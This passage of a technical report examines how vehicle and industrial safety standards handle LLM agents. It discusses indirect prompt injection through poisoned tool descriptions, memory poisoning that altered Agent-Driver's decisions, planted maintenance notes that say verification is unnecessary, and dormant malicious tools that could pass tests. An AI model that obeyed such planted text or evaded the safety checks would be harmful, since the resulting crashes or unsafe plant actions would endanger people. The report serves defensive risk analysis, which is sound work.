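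Testing is also harder for an agent whose behaviour changes with context. Engineers usually describe a test scenario by the road, the weather and the other traffic. For an LLM agent, they would also have to specify the contents of its memory and prompt, because the agent can plan differently at the same junction depending on its earlier trips.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. It covers AI components in the car and their safety-relevant interactions with outside AI, which would include a model running on a supplier's server. Under the standard, makers should also manage the data behind an AI component throughout its life. That guidance mainly concerns data for training and testing, whereas Agent-Driver reads its stored scenes while driving. A careful maker would apply the same controls to this memory and record where each scene came from.

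### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The analyst identifies what needs protection and what damage could occur, describes the threats and attack paths, and rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each attack. The two ratings determine a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

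For a function library, the damage could be a car failing to brake for an obstacle, which has a "severe" impact. The standard's example scheme for rating feasibility uses points to measure the attacker's effort. The table applies it to two invented situations. In one, the carmaker gets its tools from a private supplier and the attacker has to develop a method. In the other, the tools come from a public repository and someone has published a working attack.

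| Factor | Private supplier, no known method | Public repository, published method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 30 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

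Both columns describe the same controller in the car. A maker who did the analysis only once, before the attack became public, could accept a risk that later rises to the maximum. The standard therefore requires makers to keep monitoring for new threats and weaknesses.

The points don't account for how likely the model is to follow the planted text. In Long and Li's experiment, a description with a ready-made call was far more effective than one with a misleading claim. Both would take about the same effort to plant, so they would receive the same score. The safest assumption in a TARA is therefore that the model will do whatever the text suggests.

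Hosted models are also hard to cover under ISO/SAE 21434, because the standard allows analysts to consider infrastructure outside the vehicle but leaves it out of scope. Messages between agents are easier to include but may get too little attention. Stappen and colleagues warn that developers may trust a message with predefined data fields more than free text and skip checks on it, although the fields in Google's Agent2Agent protocol can hold almost any content.

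### Approval of cybersecurity and software updates

*UN Regulation No. 155* makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. The consolidated text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2025) includes amendments in force since January 2025. The carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system as well as an approval for each vehicle type. It must show how it manages risks from suppliers, which would include the supplier of a function library, and assess how the vehicle's parts interact with one another and with outside systems.

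An annex lists threats that the maker must consider, including Sybil attacks, which Gao and colleagues simulated with forged vehicles, and accepting information from an untrusted source. The untrusted-source entry describes indirect prompt injection quite well, although it dates from 2020. The code injection entry fits a poisoned tool description less well, because the description is ordinary text. A maker could meet a narrow reading of the rule by scanning the library for malicious code without reading the descriptions.

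UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires vehicle manufacturers to protect updates from tampering, record which software versions are in an approved system, and identify other systems that depend on the updated one. For a shared model, the dependent systems would include every agent that runs on it.

The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. This definition fits a new function library that the maker sends to the car. But the car receives no package when a provider changes a model on its own server or when an agent writes a new entry to its memory, although either change may affect how the car drives. The 20 records in the *AgentPoison* study changed Agent-Driver's decisions without altering any software.

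Regulators have discussed changes to vehicle AI for years. Meeting notes from before May 2021 on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, include an expert's comment that continuous learning in individual vehicles was an unresolved issue. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a UN working party held that new versions of AI software relevant to an approval need approval themselves. UN guidance from June 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

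The 2024 guidance is sensible but not binding, and "significantly" is hard to judge for a language model. A new version might drive identically in every standard test and still be easier to deceive with a planted sentence. A maker would therefore need to repeat its attack tests after each change of model. The simplest precaution is to run a fixed version of the model in the car. This also prevents a provider from withdrawing the model, as happened with the one LLaMAR originally used.

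### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the text of a new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists with its final amendments. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

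According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the new rules require an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". To show this, the maker submits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

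This approach suits LLM agents better than a fixed set of tests. A malicious function that activates only in a particular situation could pass any known test, whereas a safety case must include an argument for why such a function could not cause a crash. But the result depends on the assessors. If they don't know that a tool's description can influence an agent, they may accept an argument that leaves this out.

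Manufacturers can use virtual tests as evidence, but the testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). SafeCoop's simulator would probably not meet these criteria because it paused traffic until the language models had answered. A manufacturer would have to add realistic delays before using such results to support a claim that a vehicle brakes in time.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes one proposal for the accompanying guidance that would have makers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, not just a compromised unit. This would give useful earlier warning, but a maker might not count a false entry in an agent's memory as such a threat, since the control unit itself would work normally. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a second phase of work on the rules, with final proposals for amendments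 due by January 2029, so there is time to address such gaps.

The United States does not use this approval system, but it belongs to a separate treaty under which WP.29 adopted a parallel set of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists similar requirements in these rules, including a safety case and virtual, track and road tests. Each country decides how much of them to adopt into its own law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA's last guidance on automated driving dates from 2017, and the agency announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it plans to replace it in stages.

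### Industrial plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It assigns safety functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Fault correction is close to what the fault-handling agents in *From Detection to Action* do. A plant could still use such agents for ordinary control, as long as a separate safety system could shut the process down without relying on them.

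Under the standard, software that can directly influence a safety system while it is running counts as part of that system. If an agent were part of a safety function, every function it could call would therefore have to meet the same requirements as the agent. The rule doesn't specify whether a tool's description is part of the tool, but the description should count if the agent uses it to choose tools.

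IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Engineers divide a plant's equipment into zones with similar security needs and control the connections between them, which the standard calls conduits. They must keep safety equipment in a separate zone or treat the combined zone as safety-related. If an agent shared a function library with the check on its actions, engineers would have to separate the two or protect everything in the zone to the level required for safety equipment.

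A zone boundary controls who can send data but not what the data will make an agent do. IEC 62443 does require control systems to validate the content of inputs that affect their actions, which for a temperature can mean checking that it falls within a permitted range. A maintenance note that an agent reads has no equivalent range, and a note saying that verification is unnecessary, like the one in Xia's power-grid tests, can look normal.

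The most direct official advice is voluntary guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because they can invent information and may be too unreliable.

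The guidance from CISA and its partners does not rule out language models altogether. They typically run in a plant's business networks, sometimes on data exported from the control network, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. The guidance recommends sending data out to an AI system without giving the system permanent access to the control network. That arrangement suits an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that adjusts valves must be able to send commands into the control network.

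For AI that controls equipment, the agencies advise keeping a human in the loop and the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend checking AI output against other sensors, as Xia did with meter readings. But they warn that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. Human approval of each change is therefore a weak safeguard for a fast process, especially if the operator's screen shows the same false data that misled the agent.

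The agencies also tell plant owners to ask suppliers for a list of software components and for information on where AI models are hosted. The list could show that an agent and its reviewer use the same model. The guide notes that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing, so a plant owner can't simply buy a controller certified for use in a plant.

### Do the standards assume deterministic components?

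Eslami and Yu write that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules assume deterministic components, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Stappen and colleagues similarly say that TARA was developed for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces. If the standard and the rules required determinism, a manufacturer could not properly apply them to LLM agents.

Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor Regulation No. 155 contains such a condition. Both mainly prescribe a process for finding and reducing risks and leave the choice of technology open. ISO 21448 deals with performance that varies from scene to scene, and ISO/PAS 8800 is about AI. IEC 61508 comes closest to supporting the claim, because it lists predictable behaviour among the properties of a good software architecture and recommends techniques that make timing predictable. But this is a preference for certain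 designs in safety functions, and it doesn't apply to the automotive standards.

The researchers are right that the methods fit LLM agents poorly, but the main reason is that the standards treat data and instructions as different things, while a language model can take any text in its prompt as an instruction. Randomness matters less. Agent-Driver's perception agent nearly always called a poisoned function, which is highly predictable behavior. Even if it had done so every time, a TARA that treated the function's description as documentation would have missed the attack.

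### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that a corrupted tool cannot cause a collision. The car has a controller like Agent-Driver, signed tools, and a deterministic safety check that uses its own lidar detector. The attacker can alter any function in the tool library, including its description, but not the sensors or the safety check.

The maker can support the claim by showing either that no corrupted tool will ever run (prevention) or that the car will avoid a collision even if one does (containment). The table divides prevention into sub-claims P1 and P2 and containment into C1 to C4.

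| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| P1. The car runs only approved tools | Tests that alter each function and description, one at a time | Partly supported: signatures are well understood, but nobody seems to have tested them in such a controller |
| P2. No approved tool is malicious | Review of code and descriptions; tests with deliberately hidden malicious functions | Empty: no published test shows that reviewers would find a function that waits for a particular situation |
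| C1. A corrupted tool cannot affect the check, its data or the brakes | Dependency analysis; tests in which every tool misbehaves | Partly supported: Bansal and colleagues proved which shared data would break the guarantee, but did not test LLM agents |
| C2. The car stops for stationary obstacles in its lane | Proof of stopping distance; simulation and track tests | Supported for obstacles that the lidar detector is certain to find |
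| C3. The car avoids moving road users and does not swerve into anything | Closed-loop tests with traffic and pedestrians | Empty: the guarantee excludes crossing pedestrians, and the tests had no other traffic |
| C4. Needless braking does not cause a collision | Closed-loop tests with vehicles close behind | Empty: the attack studies on tools used recordings, in which other vehicles cannot react |

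The claim holds if

(P1 and P2) or (C1 and C2 and C3 and C4)

On present evidence, prevention fails at P2, because a compromised supplier could sign a malicious tool, and containment fails at C3 and C4. More tests of signatures or stopping distances would not fill these gaps, so the claim would still fail.

A narrower claim might succeed, such as one for a slow shuttle on a fenced site with no pedestrians or other vehicles. C4 and the part of C3 about other road users would then depend on the fence and site rules, not on the agents. The maker would still have to show that the shuttle couldn't swerve into a wall and complete the evidence for C1. This claim covers far less than a car on a public road would need, but engineers could realistically test it.

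The number of trials also matters. If the chance of a collision when a tool is corrupted were 1% per trial, 299 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of passing without a collision (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), so fewer than 299 collision-free trials would be weak evidence that the chance is below 1%. Even 299 would be little evidence of safety against an attacker who chose the worst situation. Testers who know how the check works should run some of the trials and try to defeat it, as Xia did with an early version of the new voltage check.

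The containment argument makes it easier to change the language model. If C1 and C2 hold whatever the agents propose, a new model doesn't invalidate them, and the maker need not prove that the model resists every planted sentence. The maker would have to repeat the work if it changed the lidar detector, the lane detection that the check uses, or the connection to the brakes. A new model might also brake more often without reason, so the maker would need to recheck any evidence for C4.
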